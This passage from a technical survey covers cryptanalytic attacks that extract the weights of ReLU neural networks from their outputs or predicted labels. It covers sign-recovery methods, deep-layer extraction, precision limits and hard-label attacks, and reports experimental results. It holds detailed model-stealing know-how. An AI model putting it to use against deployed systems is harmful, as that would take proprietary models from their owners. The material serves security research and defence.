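The test can give the wrong sign at a single critical point, so the attacker repeats it at 200 critical points of the same neuron and takes a majority vote. Different points usually have different active neurons in the later layers, so the effects that make up $S$ and $N$ change from one point to the next. The confidence is the share of votes for the winning sign. When the network has several outputs, the attacker compares the lengths of the two vectors of output changes, which makes a wrong result less likely. For a layer of 256 neurons, the test takes 153,600 queries,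 not counting those needed to find the critical points and check that no other neuron switches.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate how the loss of control affects the vote when weights are random. If the attacker can move a layer's input in all $n$ directions, the target neuron moves about as much as all the other neurons combined. With only $d$ directions, the target's movement shrinks to about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of its original size and the others' movement stays the same. When $d = 68$ and $n = 256$, this fraction is about 0.52.

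They ran Neuron Wiggle on every layer of the classifier, including those for which they had better methods.

| Hidden layer | Average degrees of freedom at random inputs | Correct signs with Neuron Wiggle, out of 256 | Method chosen for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 255 | SOE |
| 2 | 127 | 254 | SOE |
| 3 | 80 | 256 | Neuron Wiggle |
| 4 | 71 | 256 | Neuron Wiggle |
| 5 | 68 | 256 | Neuron Wiggle |
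| 6 | 68 | 256 | Neuron Wiggle |
| 7 | 68 | 253 | Neuron Wiggle |
| 8 | 68 | 252 | last-layer method |

All ten errors had low confidence. For example, one neuron in the seventh layer received 105 votes for the wrong sign and 95 for the right one. The researchers flagged the least confident tenth of the neurons in each layer for a second analysis and expected that using more critical points would correct the errors.

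Neuron Wiggle took 234 seconds per neuron on average. An attacker can process a layer's neurons in parallel, and the researchers estimate that all eight layers would take about 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. On a single core, one layer would take more than 16 hours. Finding critical points took about 110 seconds per neuron in the trained classifier, compared with 10 seconds in a random network of similar size, partly because some trained neurons are almost never active.

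Neuron Wiggle also works on expansive networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues built a 100-200-200-200-10 network with random weights, in which no hidden layer can have preimages for all small hidden states. An attacker can move any of its layers in at most 100 directions, half as many as SOE needs. Neuron Wiggle recovered all 400 signs in the first two hidden layers in less than 20 seconds per neuron, even for neurons with a confidence close to 0.5.

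If a layer is much wider than the input or an earlier layer, changes in the other neurons can outweigh the change in the target neuron. Very narrow layers are also difficult, because random weight vectors with few entries are often nearly parallel, so a change aimed at one neuron moves others almost as much. In the last hidden layer, the outgoing weights are the same at every critical point, so a neuron with a small outgoing weight has a weak effect at all of them and the votes can be wrong every time.

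### The last hidden layer

Constant outgoing weights also make an exact method possible. After the last hidden layer there are no more ReLUs, so for a single output

$$f(x) = \sum_k c_k\,\sigma(h_k) + b,$$

with the same $c_k$ and $b$ at every input. The attacker first finds each $c_k$, in the scale of his own copy, from the second difference at a critical point of neuron $k$. This measurement doesn't depend on the neuron's sign.

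Let $\hat h_k$ be the value of neuron $k$ in his copy, and let $s_k$ be 1 if his sign for it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The neuron contributes $c_k\sigma(\hat h_k)$ in the first case and $c_k\sigma(-\hat h_k)$ in the second. Since $\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t) = t$, the output satisfies

$$f(x) - \sum_k c_k\,\sigma(-\hat h_k) = \sum_k s_k c_k \hat h_k + b.$$

The attacker can compute the left side, so each input gives one linear equation in the unknowns $s_k$ and $b$. For a layer of 256 neurons, 257 suitable inputs are enough to solve for them.

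The inputs can come from different linear regions, so the 68 degrees of freedom at a typical input do not limit the attacker, as long as the hidden states at all the inputs, taken together, vary in enough directions. On the classifier, the method recovered all 256 signs of the eighth layer in about three minutes, using 266 queries for the equations.

### What sign recovery costs in a full attack

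Canales-Martínez and colleagues had recovered the signs but taken the signatures as given. To time each step, Foerster and colleagues combined that sign recovery with the 2020 signature method in a single program. In the second layer of a 100-50-50-1 network, recovering the signatures took about 200 seconds and recovering the signs about 20. After some changes, the signs took less than 2 seconds. Sign recovery, the slowest part of the 2020 attack, was now among the fastest.

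Much of the gain came from using 15 critical points per neuron instead of 200. In many networks, the share of correct signs stopped rising after 15 to 25 points, contrary to the expectation that more points would fix the remaining errors.

Foerster and colleagues found that the neurons whose signs Neuron Wiggle had trouble recovering have weights close to those of other neurons in the same layer. They tested this by changing the weights of two such neurons. The method recovered the right sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron away from its neighbours, and the wrong sign, also with high confidence, when they moved it closer. Majority voting helps only if the errors at different critical points are largely unrelated, and for these neurons they were not.

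For neurons with a confidence below 0.6, Foerster and colleagues therefore return to exhaustive search. They start a separate run to recover the next layer for each combination of the doubtful signs, and stop the runs that produce errors. In their tests a layer had at most ten low-confidence or wrong neurons, so they would need up to 1,024 parallel runs.

An attacker can't ignore these neurons, because a single wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the next layer. Wrong signs also make the copy itself less accurate. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, one wrong sign in the second layer reduced accuracy to 94.5% relative to the original network. Five wrong signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%.

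Signature recovery was harder on networks trained on real data. For the second layer of a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it took about 135 seconds when the network had been trained on random data. When the network had been trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, it took between 8 and 78 minutes on average, depending on the random seed for training. Many neurons in such networks are rarely active, which makes their critical points hard to find. Foerster and colleagues write that the 2020 tests used only networks trained on random data, but Carlini and colleagues describe their 784-128-1 network as trained on MNIST.

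Depth hindered the attacks more than width did. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, 36 hours of signature recovery succeeded for 6 of the 16 neurons in layer 4 and none in layer 8.

### Extraction to eight layers

Liu and colleagues traced this failure to the two weaknesses in signature recovery described earlier: equations with many solutions and false matches between deeper neurons. The equations have many solutions because of the same loss of control that stops SOE.

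Suppose two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second. The attacker wants the three weights that connect those second-layer neurons to a neuron in the third layer. Since only two first-layer neurons are active, he can move the second layer's output in at most two directions. His measurements therefore confine the three weights, up to scale, to a plane through the origin, and the 2020 method returns some vector in that plane. Another critical point of the same neuron, with different neurons active in the first layer, gives another plane. The true weights lie in both planes, so the line where they meet gives the signature.

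But two different planes through the origin always meet in a line, even if the critical points belong to different neurons. To avoid such false matches, Liu and colleagues combine two points only when there are more equations than unknowns. If each point lacks one direction, at least four previous-layer neurons must be active at both. This example has only three, so their method would reject the pair and look for others.

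Liu and colleagues also retested sign recovery on the CIFAR-10 classifier of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, with all earlier layers known. With a limit of one million critical points, Neuron Wiggle alone made 15 errors in layers 2 to 8. Their combination of Neuron Wiggle and SOE, which drops neurons that are very probably inactive from the equations, made none. With 68 independent equations for 256 neurons, the attacker must identify 188 inactive neurons from the most confident votes. Adding equations from nearby linear regions where the later layers behave the same can reduce that number.

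The combined method helped more in narrow layers. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, Neuron Wiggle got every sign right only in layers 6 and 7, and made three errors in each of layers 3, 4 and 8. The combined method made no errors. In layers 4, 5 and 8, the additional regions supplied all the equations it needed, so it used no votes.

They then ran the whole attack on three networks with known architectures, recovering signatures and signs from queries alone. The networks computed their outputs in 64-bit arithmetic.

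| Network | Hidden layers recovered | Time | Queries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 inputs, eight layers of 8 | 8 | 19.5 hours | 930 million | 73% |
| MNIST, 784 inputs, eight layers of 8 | 8 | 1.8 hours | 300 million | 75% |
| MNIST, 784 inputs, eight layers of 16 | 6 | stopped at layer 7 | not applicable | not applicable |

Coverage is the share of inputs at which the copy has every weight that could affect the output. Liu and colleagues measured it for inputs with coordinates between $-1000$ and 1000. The relative error was at most $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ on 74% of these inputs for the CIFAR-10 copy, and at most $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ on 75% for the smaller MNIST copy.

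They recovered 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's effective weights, meaning those that can influence the output for some allowed input. This percentage is much higher than the coverage because about 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is easy to recover. A single missing weight in a deeper layer can affect many inputs, and in this network one missing fourth-layer weight affected 23% of inputs.

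Some weights cannot be recovered however many critical points the attacker collects. To measure the weight from neuron A to neuron B, the attacker needs a critical point of B at which A is active. If A is inactive at all of B's critical points, the weight cannot be measured, even though it may still matter at other inputs where both neurons are active. The smaller MNIST network had eight such weights. In tests where the earlier layers were known, increasing the number of critical points from 3,000 to 6,000 left all eight unrecovered and raised coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%.

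In the network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures in layer 7, and with low precision. This was not enough to determine the signs, so the extraction ended there. When Liu and colleagues attacked each layer of the same network separately, with the earlier layers given exactly, they recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer from the fourth on. Errors that build up from layer to layer therefore account for much of the difference. Liu and colleagues name floating-point error as the main remaining limitation of the full attack.

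The experiments on wide networks tested only parts of the attack. False matches were rare in the fourth layer of a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons. There, 100,000 critical points produced 189 groups of at least three matching signatures, and only three of these groups came from other layers. But comparing the solution sets of so many points is slow, and the work grows at least with the square of the number of points.

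### Lower precision

A network that computes in lower precision rounds its outputs more coarsely, which makes slopes harder to measure. Near 1, neighbouring numbers differ by about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, $10^{-7}$ in 32-bit and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. If the attacker estimates a slope from two outputs near 1, at inputs 0.001 apart, rounding can change the estimate by about $10^{-13}$, $10^{-4}$ or 1 respectively. A larger gap between the inputs reduces this error but is more likely to cross the boundary of another neuron.

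Foerster and colleagues report that sign recovery works as well in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. This appears to refer to the attacker's own calculations, because their program still rejects a critical point only when the two output changes differ by less than $10^{-13}$. For outputs near 1, differences that small are visible only if the network returns its outputs in 64-bit precision.

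The attack itself introduces some avoidable error. In one layer of an MNIST network, Liu and colleagues found that the neurons' unknown factors ranged from 0.56 to 162, which made the equations for the next layer very sensitive to small errors. Rescaling the columns to similar sizes made partial signatures in the third layer about ten times more precise.

Abad and colleagues reduce the effect of rounding by using all of the network's outputs. At a critical point, they estimate the slope of every output in every input direction on both sides and subtract one matrix of slopes from the other. Without rounding, each row of the difference is a multiple of the same signature. For a signature $(1, -3, 2)$, the rows for two outputs might be $(1, -3, 2)$ and $(-2, 6, -4)$. With rounding, the rows are no longer exact multiples, so they use a singular value decomposition to find the direction that best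 fits all the rows. This takes no extra queries, since the network returns all its outputs for each query.

The experiments compared estimates based on all outputs with estimates based on a single output, for networks computing in 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Using all outputs improved the recovered weights, especially in 32-bit. Longer steps helped only when there was a reliable way to check that a step stayed inside one linear region. In low precision, the check sometimes accepted steps that crossed a boundary, which could make the estimates worse. The experiments concern signatures, so they don't show that an attacker can extract a complete deep network that computes in 16 bits.

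### Are these attacks limited to small, contracting networks?

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of attack, which infers weights from a device's power consumption. As background, they say that the polynomial-time attacks on network outputs rely on high-precision models and target only "relatively small or simple contracting" ReLU networks. They conclude that these attacks do not apply to the larger convolutional networks in their study, which are not contracting and compute in 16 bits.

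The experiments do not support the restriction to contracting networks. Carlini and colleagues extracted the 10-20-20-1 network in 2020, although their sign search takes exponential time. Neuron Wiggle then recovered signs in polynomial time in layers twice as wide as the input, and Shen and colleagues have since extracted complete expansive networks. The preimage test requires layers that don't widen, and SOE on its own needs enough local control, but an attacker can recover signs without either. A very large expansion would still hinder Neuron Wiggle.

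The networks that have been completely extracted are small. The 784-128-1 network has about 100,000 weights but only one hidden layer, and the eight-layer networks that Liu and colleagues extracted have eight neurons per layer. The classifier with 1.2 million parameters is much larger, but the attack on it recovered only the signs.

Complete extraction also still requires high precision in these experiments. Abad and colleagues show that 32-bit and 16-bit outputs still leak information about signatures, but Liu and colleagues ran into numerical errors even with 64-bit outputs.

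Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect their method to work on convolutional networks without changes, but they tested it only on fully connected ones. Qaiss and colleagues mention newer work by Coqueret and colleagues that extends this kind of extraction to networks that are not fully connected.

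## Attacks that see only the predicted class

An image classifier usually computes one number for each class, such as "dog" or "car", and returns only the class with the largest number. An attacker in this hard-label setting cannot check whether $f(x_-) = f(x^*)$, because many different outputs give the same label. The attacker also cannot see most kinks in the output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the earlier extraction papers had described hiding the outputs as a defence.

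### Working from the decision boundary

The attacker can still find the points where the label changes. A binary search between a "dog" input and a "car" input ends at a point where the two largest outputs are equal. These points form the decision boundary, which is flat inside each linear region.

To find the direction of the boundary's normal vector $g$, the attacker moves a small distance $\alpha$ along coordinate $i$ from a point on the boundary, then searches along coordinate 1 for the distance $\beta_i$ back to the boundary. Then $\alpha g_i + \beta_i g_1 = 0$, so $g_i/g_1 = -\beta_i/\alpha$. This gives the direction of $g$ but not its length, because multiplying all outputs by the same positive number changes no label.

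For example, the earlier two-neuron network has hidden state $h = (x_1 - x_2,\; x_1 + x_2)$, and we can label an input 1 if $\sigma(h_1) + 2\sigma(h_2) > 4$ and 0 otherwise. Where both neurons are active, the boundary is $3x_1 + x_2 = 4$, with normal $(3, 1)$. Where only the second is active, it is $2x_1 + 2x_2 = 4$, with normal $(2, 2)$. The two pieces meet at $(1, 1)$, where the first neuron is critical. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) calls a critical point on a decision boundary a dual point.

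The difference between the two normals is $(1, -1)$, which is the first neuron's weight vector. But the attacker knows only the normals' directions, so if he writes them as $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ and subtracts, he gets $(2, 0)$ instead.

### The preimage test with labels only

A version of the preimage test still works at a dual point, though it does not come from a published attack. When the attacker moves a neuron to its inactive side and holds the rest of the layer fixed, the outputs stay the same. The two classes therefore also tie at the preimage of the new state, and inputs near it normally get different labels. If the attacker moves the neuron to its active side instead, the tie normally breaks and all inputs near the preimage get the same label.

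Suppose the attacker has the wrong sign for the first row, $(-1, 1)$, and starts from $(1, 1)$, where his copy gives the state $(0, 2)$. In his copy, the state $(1, 2)$ has the preimage $(0.5, 1.5)$. Adding 0.01 to both coordinates gives the label 1, and subtracting 0.01 gives 0, so this point is on the boundary. The state $(-1, 2)$ has the preimage $(1.5, 0.5)$, where all nearby labels are 1. The neuron is inactive at $(0.5, 1.5)$, where his copy gives it the value 1, so he negates the row.

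This test needs preimages around a hidden state where two classes tie. But a network can be sufficiently contractive without having them, because the two classes may tie only at hidden states far from zero. In the example, every hidden state within 1.79 of zero has the label 0. The attacker can count on having the preimages if the network is onto up to that layer.

### The first hard-label attack

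Chen and colleagues consider networks with a single output, so the label shows only whether the output is positive. The attacker cannot distinguish $f$ from $c f$ for any $c > 0$, so Chen and colleagues accept a copy that computes $c f(x)$.

Their attack uses patterns of active neurons across the whole network. Each pattern corresponds to one affine map, and the attacker can recover information about that map from decision-boundary points with the pattern. For a network with $n$ hidden neurons, $n + 1$ particular patterns are enough to determine all the weights. The attacker therefore needs boundary points with these patterns, but he doesn't have to produce chosen hidden states. He finds the signs by trying every combination.

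Carlini and colleagues say this attack needs polynomially many queries but exponential time. But Chen and colleagues themselves give a query count of about $d_0 \cdot 2^n \log_2(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the chosen precision, so the queries also grow exponentially with the number of neurons $n$. The running time for $k$ hidden layers is on the order of $n\,2^{n^2+n+k}$. With two hidden layers, this is about $2^{24}$ for four neurons and about $2^{426}$ for twenty.

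The experiments attacked networks with up to $10^5$ parameters, which took several hours on one core. According to Carlini and colleagues, none of the networks had more than four hidden neurons. Most of the parameters in the largest ones must therefore be weights from the input to the first hidden layer.

### Following bends in the boundary

Carlini and colleagues replaced the critical points of the earlier attacks with dual points. To find one, the attacker walks along a flat piece of the decision boundary until the boundary bends, which can happen only where some neuron switches. The attacker then measures the boundary's normals on both sides of the bend.

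The boundary bends along a flat set of dimension $d_0 - 2$, which lies inside the critical surface of the neuron that switches. With four inputs, this set is a plane. The directions in two such planes normally span all four dimensions, but if both planes belong to the same first-layer neuron, they span only three, and the missing direction is the neuron's signature. In deeper layers, the attacker first uses $\Gamma$ to map the directions to the input of the layer under attack. The attack needs at least two dual points per neuron, and usually more in deeper layers.

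To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at one of its dual points and walks along the decision boundary in both directions until a later neuron switches, choosing directions that change the target neuron's value quickly. On the active side, the target neuron passes its change on to later layers, so a later neuron is likely to switch sooner. The attacker therefore takes the side with the shorter walk to be the active one, and repeats the comparison at hundreds of dual points. Tang and colleagues call this method Future Toggle. Like Neuron Wiggle, it relies on a statistical difference between the two sides and doesn't need to hold the rest of the layer fixed.

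Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a 3072-256-256-256-64-10 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. However, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* points out that the program for the sign-recovery experiment calculated the boundary normals from the true weights and detected switches from the network's internal values. A real attacker would not have access to those weights or values. Carlini and colleagues later added a complete attack that used only labels, but they demonstrated it on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

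Tang and colleagues measured how well Future Toggle works on a network with the same layer widths. They chose ten neurons in each hidden layer and tried 1,000 dual points per neuron.

| Hidden layer | Bends from known layers per dual point | Dual points that gave a vote | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 99.7% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 1.58 | 94.7% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 6.73 | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 12.45 | 3.2% | 52.8% |

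The attacker must measure a new normal and keep walking whenever a neuron in a layer he already knows bends the boundary. The last hidden layer has no later neurons, so he walks until he meets the boundary of another class, which may be too far away. The votes are also only slightly more accurate than guessing. If each vote is right with probability 0.55, independently of the others, about 1,000 votes are enough for 99% confidence in one sign.

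### Neurons that almost never switch

Every step so far depends on the attacker finding dual points for each neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this can take exponentially many queries in deep networks. They call a neuron $\varepsilon$-persistent if it is inactive with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on inputs from a given distribution, and $\varepsilon$-dead if it is active with probability at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker who makes far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ queries is unlikely to see such a neuron switch.

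To see how common these neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The networks classified 94.7% and 84.8% of test images correctly. For each layer, they used Gaussian random inputs to find the lowest probability of any neuron being active and the lowest probability of any neuron being inactive. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth.

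They then collected a million dual points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. In the tenth layer, a neuron's share was roughly proportional to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that it is active. By this rule, a neuron that is inactive on one input in a million yields dual points about 250,000 times less often than one that is active half the time.

The attacker can leave a dead neuron out of his copy with little harm. But a persistent neuron sends a changing value to the next layer on almost every input, so leaving it out gives him wrong signatures there.

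The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Take a neuron in the next layer and consider small input changes that keep it critical. Let $u$ be the resulting changes in the outputs of the known neurons, and $z$ the change in the output of the missing persistent neuron. If $w$ and $w_p$ are the corresponding weights, then

$$w \cdot u + w_p z = 0.$$

The attacker doesn't know about $z$, so he looks for the unit vector $w$ that makes the average of $(w \cdot u)^2$ as small as possible. Write $\tilde G$ for the average of $uu^\top$, $\beta$ for the average of $zu$ and $\alpha$ for the average of $z^2$. Multiplying the equation by $z$ and averaging gives $w_p = -\beta \cdot w/\alpha$. Multiplying it by $u$, averaging and substituting for $w_p$ gives

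$$\Big(\tilde G - \frac{\beta\beta^\top}{\alpha}\Big) w = 0.$$

The true weights satisfy this equation, but the attacker uses only $\tilde G$. If $\beta \cdot w = 0$, the extra term vanishes and the attacker recovers the correct signature. Except in special cases like this, the recovered signature points in the wrong direction, even with exact arithmetic.

Ito and colleagues tested this by leaving out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and recovering neurons in the tenth. The error shrank as they added dual points but then levelled off. The remaining error, $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true and recovered signatures, was smaller in wider networks. It was roughly proportional to $d^{-1.12}$ for MNIST and $d^{-1.51}$ for Fashion-MNIST, where $d$ is the width. An attacker cannot use this to reduce the error because he doesn't choose the width.

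These results are consistent with the attack on the 832-neuron classifier, which has only four hidden layers. Carlini and colleagues had also remarked that always-active neurons are rare. But a single always-active neuron can stop the extraction, and it is harder to rule one out in deeper networks.

### What a switch requires of the hidden states

An attacker can recover a neuron from its own switch only if some reachable hidden state makes that neuron's value zero. This is a much weaker condition than having a ball of reachable states around zero. In the earlier two-layer example with bias $(-3, -1)$, each second-layer neuron has critical points even though no hidden state within 0.44 of zero has a preimage. If the attacker sees only labels, the critical point must also lie on a decision boundary.

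A neuron that is active on every input fails even this weaker requirement. Such a neuron is also a failure certificate by itself, so a sufficiently contractive layer has none.

Even in a sufficiently contractive network, the switches can be hard to find with random inputs. The probabilities that Ito and colleagues measured depend on the input distribution, and an attacker who can compute preimages can search more effectively. Suppose the network is onto up to layer $j - 1$, so the attacker can make this layer output any non-negative vector. He can then set one neuron's output to a large value and all the others to zero, which makes every neuron in layer $j$ with a negative weight from that neuron inactive. Repeating this for each neuron of layer $j - 1$ switches off, at least once, every neuron in layer $j$ that has a negative incoming weight.

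Nobody appears to have tested this search, and it would not have helped much in these experiments. When all hidden layers have the same width, only the first can be onto, so the search reaches persistent neurons only in the second layer. An attacker who sees only labels would also need to find a decision boundary where the neuron switches.

### Cross-layer extraction

Ito and colleagues instead recover persistent neurons from the next layer. As long as a neuron stays active, its ReLU changes nothing, so its output is an affine function of the previous layer's output.

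For instance, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be outputs of a known layer. In the next layer, one neuron has the known output $q$, and another always outputs $p = 2z_1 + z_2 + 5$. Suppose a neuron one layer further on has the value

$$3q - p + 1 = 3q - 2z_1 - z_2 - 4.$$

The attacker can compute $q$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ at any input. He recovers $(3, -2, -1)$ up to a factor from enough critical points of this last neuron. The last two entries give the persistent neuron's signature, $(2, 1)$. He adds this neuron to his copy without a ReLU. He does not need its sign or bias, because he can correct for both in the next layer.

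Grouping the dual points is harder than before because, near any single point, $q$ is itself an affine function of $z_1$ and $z_2$, so several combinations of the three fit equally well. The usual comparison of two dual points therefore always finds a match, even when the points belong to different neurons. Ito and colleagues compare more points at once and solve an eigenvalue problem to separate the combination they want from those that fit automatically. In tests on MNIST networks, three dual points were enough to tell true matches from false ones with 128 or 256 neurons per layer, and four were enough with 64. Searching all triples takes time cubic in the number of dual points.

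If a layer has several persistent neurons, each neuron in the next layer reveals only a weighted sum of their weight vectors. The attacker collects several of these sums and uses a set of linearly independent ones as substitute neurons, again without ReLUs. The number of independent sums is the attacker's estimate of the number of persistent neurons. Ito and colleagues tested fourth layers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, in networks of width 64, 128 and 256. They found the right number each time, and the space spanned by the recovered vectors differed from the true one by an angle of about $10^{-8}$.

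The copy goes wrong on any input that deactivates a supposedly persistent neuron or activates a supposedly dead one. With $n$ $\varepsilon$-persistent and $m$ $\varepsilon$-dead neurons, the probability of this is at most $(n + m)\varepsilon$ for an input drawn from the chosen distribution. For 20 such neurons with $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the bound is $2 \times 10^{-8}$. The objection therefore rules out recovering every neuron from its own switch in polynomial time, but not an efficient extraction that is correct on almost all inputs. The analysis assumes that the attacker measures dual points without noise, which Ito and colleagues leave as an open engineering problem.

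Earlier researchers had also considered persistent neurons. Ito and colleagues report that Canales-Martínez and colleagues mentioned the possibility but found none in their classifier. Liu and colleagues observed neurons that were almost always active, but argued that the attacker doesn't need to identify them individually because he can absorb them when recovering the final layer.

This reply works when the persistent neuron is in the last hidden layer. The network's output then contains an extra affine function of the previous layer's output, and the attacker can solve for it along with the final weights. If the persistent neuron is in an earlier layer, the attacker has to recover the next layer's signatures before reaching the final layer, and those signatures will be wrong if he ignores the neuron. Cross-layer extraction accounts for the neuron at that stage by connecting the next layer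 directly to the layer before the neuron's. The same difficulty arises in raw-output attacks. Ito and colleagues expect a similar technique to work there but have not developed one.

### Solving for signs on the boundary

Canales-Martínez and Santos adapted SOE to labels in 2025. The attacker starts at a point on the decision boundary and makes small moves that stay on the same flat piece. The difference between the two tied outputs remains zero, so every move gives an equation

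$$c \cdot y_k = 0,$$

where $y_k$ is the change in the supposed hidden state and $c$ is the layer's unknown effect on the difference. The equations determine $c$ only up to a factor, but its zero entries still show which neurons are inactive. A layer of $d$ neurons therefore needs $d - 1$ independent equations.

In the example classifier, $(0.5, 1.5)$ lies on the boundary. Moving along the boundary in the direction $(1, -1)$ changes the supposed hidden state by $(-2, 0)$, so $c_1 = 0$ and the first neuron is inactive. The attacker's copy gives this neuron the value 1 at that point, so the neuron's sign in the copy is wrong.

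Tang and colleagues state that this method typically recovers only the first hidden layer, unless the network is "sufficiently contractive". By this they mean that the attacker can move the layer's hidden state in all $d$ directions, which requires the input and every earlier layer to have at least $d$ coordinates. They do not mean that small hidden states must have preimages. In a network that never widens, the method may also recover the second layer, but the attacker would need a boundary point at which enough first-layer neurons are active, and such a point may not exist.

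As in Liu and colleagues' raw-output version, Tang and colleagues reach deeper layers by dropping neurons that are probably inactive and combining equations from several inputs. With only labels, these inputs must all lie on the boundary between the same two classes. Each point's normal has a different unknown length, so they project the equations to remove it. If $m$ unknowns remain after they drop the neurons, the combined equations must have rank $m - 1$.

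### Normal Alignment

Tang and colleagues needed a more reliable vote than Future Toggle to decide which neurons to drop. Their method, Normal Alignment, compares the two boundary normals at a dual point. The normal on the active side includes the target neuron's weights, so it tends to be longer. The attacker cannot measure the lengths, but Tang and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional cases, the longer normal is also more closely aligned with the neuron's signature. The attacker can compute this alignment from directions alone.

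At the dual point $(1, 1)$ in the example, the normals point along $(3, 1)/\sqrt{10}$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Their inner products with the supposed row $(-1, 1)$ have absolute values 0.63 and 0. The attacker concludes that the neuron is active where the normal points along $(3, 1)$, the side where $x_1 > x_2$. His copy makes the neuron negative there, so he negates the row.

In deeper layers, he uses the projections of the normals onto the space of control, so he doesn't need full control. Let $a$ be the target neuron's projected weight vector and $a_i$ those of the other active neurons in its layer. If their effects on the output difference are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, a single comparison is correct with probability

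$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\frac{\|a\|^2}{\sqrt{\|a\|^4 + 4\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \sum_i (a \cdot a_i)^2.$$

If $a$ is perpendicular to all the other vectors, as in the example, then $\tau = 0$ and the comparison is always correct. Neurons with weights similar to those of others in the layer are harder, as with Neuron Wiggle.

Across four CIFAR-10 networks with three hidden layers, the formula predicted an average of 66% correct votes, and Tang and colleagues observed 70%, even though the active-side normal was typically only 0.2% to 1.6% longer, depending on the layer. The next table gives the number of correct signs in their larger tests, in which they assumed that the attacker already had the earlier layers, the target layer's signatures and the dual points.

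| Network | Future Toggle, 1,000 dual points per neuron | Normal Alignment, 200 dual points | Normal Alignment with extended SOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 192 inputs, eight layers of 64 | 470 of 512 | 495 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| MNIST, 64-96-96-96-32-10 | 277 of 320 | 307 of 320 | 320 of 320 |
| CIFAR-10, 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | not reported | 830 of 832 | 832 of 832 |

Combining Future Toggle with the extended SOE still left errors, some in signs with high confidence. To correct them by exhaustive search, an attacker would have to try $2^{52}$ sign patterns for the smaller CIFAR-10 network and $2^{82}$ for the MNIST network.

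Normal Alignment with the extended SOE took about 28 minutes on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 39 minutes on the MNIST network. The CIFAR-10 programs calculated the normals from the true weights, and Tang and colleagues estimate that measuring them would take about 2.3 billion queries. The MNIST attack measured its normals from labels, using about 440 million queries. The 832-neuron network took an hour and 43 minutes on eight cores. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that Future Toggle would take 8.5 hours on a 256-core server.

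The MNIST network is expansive, with 64 inputs and 96 first-layer neurons. The equations can determine at most 64 unknowns in that layer, so the attacker has to identify at least 32 inactive neurons by voting. In the third layer of the 832-neuron network, the attacker dropped 191 of the 256 unknowns. The method therefore doesn't depend on the width chain, but the votes must correctly identify enough inactive neurons.

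### A complete extraction from labels

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo combine all the steps into an attack that uses only labels. Their sign method also compares the two normals at each dual point with the neuron's signature. On each side, it measures how much the cosine of the angle between the normal and the signature varies across dual points, instead of counting votes. This variation is larger on the active side.

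The simple version soon fails in deeper layers because the map $\Gamma$ stretches some directions much more than others. A weighted version corrects for this using the other signatures in the layer and works within the space of control. It reuses the dual points from signature recovery, so it often needs no extra queries. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it used 50 dual points per neuron and recovered the correct sign for 506 of the 510 neurons in layers 2 to 5 that were neither persistent nor dead.

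The complete attack also has to reject false signatures and fill in missing weights. The researchers recover some of the missing weights by cross-layer extraction, and they correct wrong signs by checking them against the normals already measured. They extracted networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attack recovered every neuron except dead and almost dead ones. Each copy gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 Gaussian random inputs. The researchers believe this is the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone.

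With random weights, a sixth layer in a network of this width would be sufficiently contractive with probability $2^{-80}$. The attack never computes a preimage.
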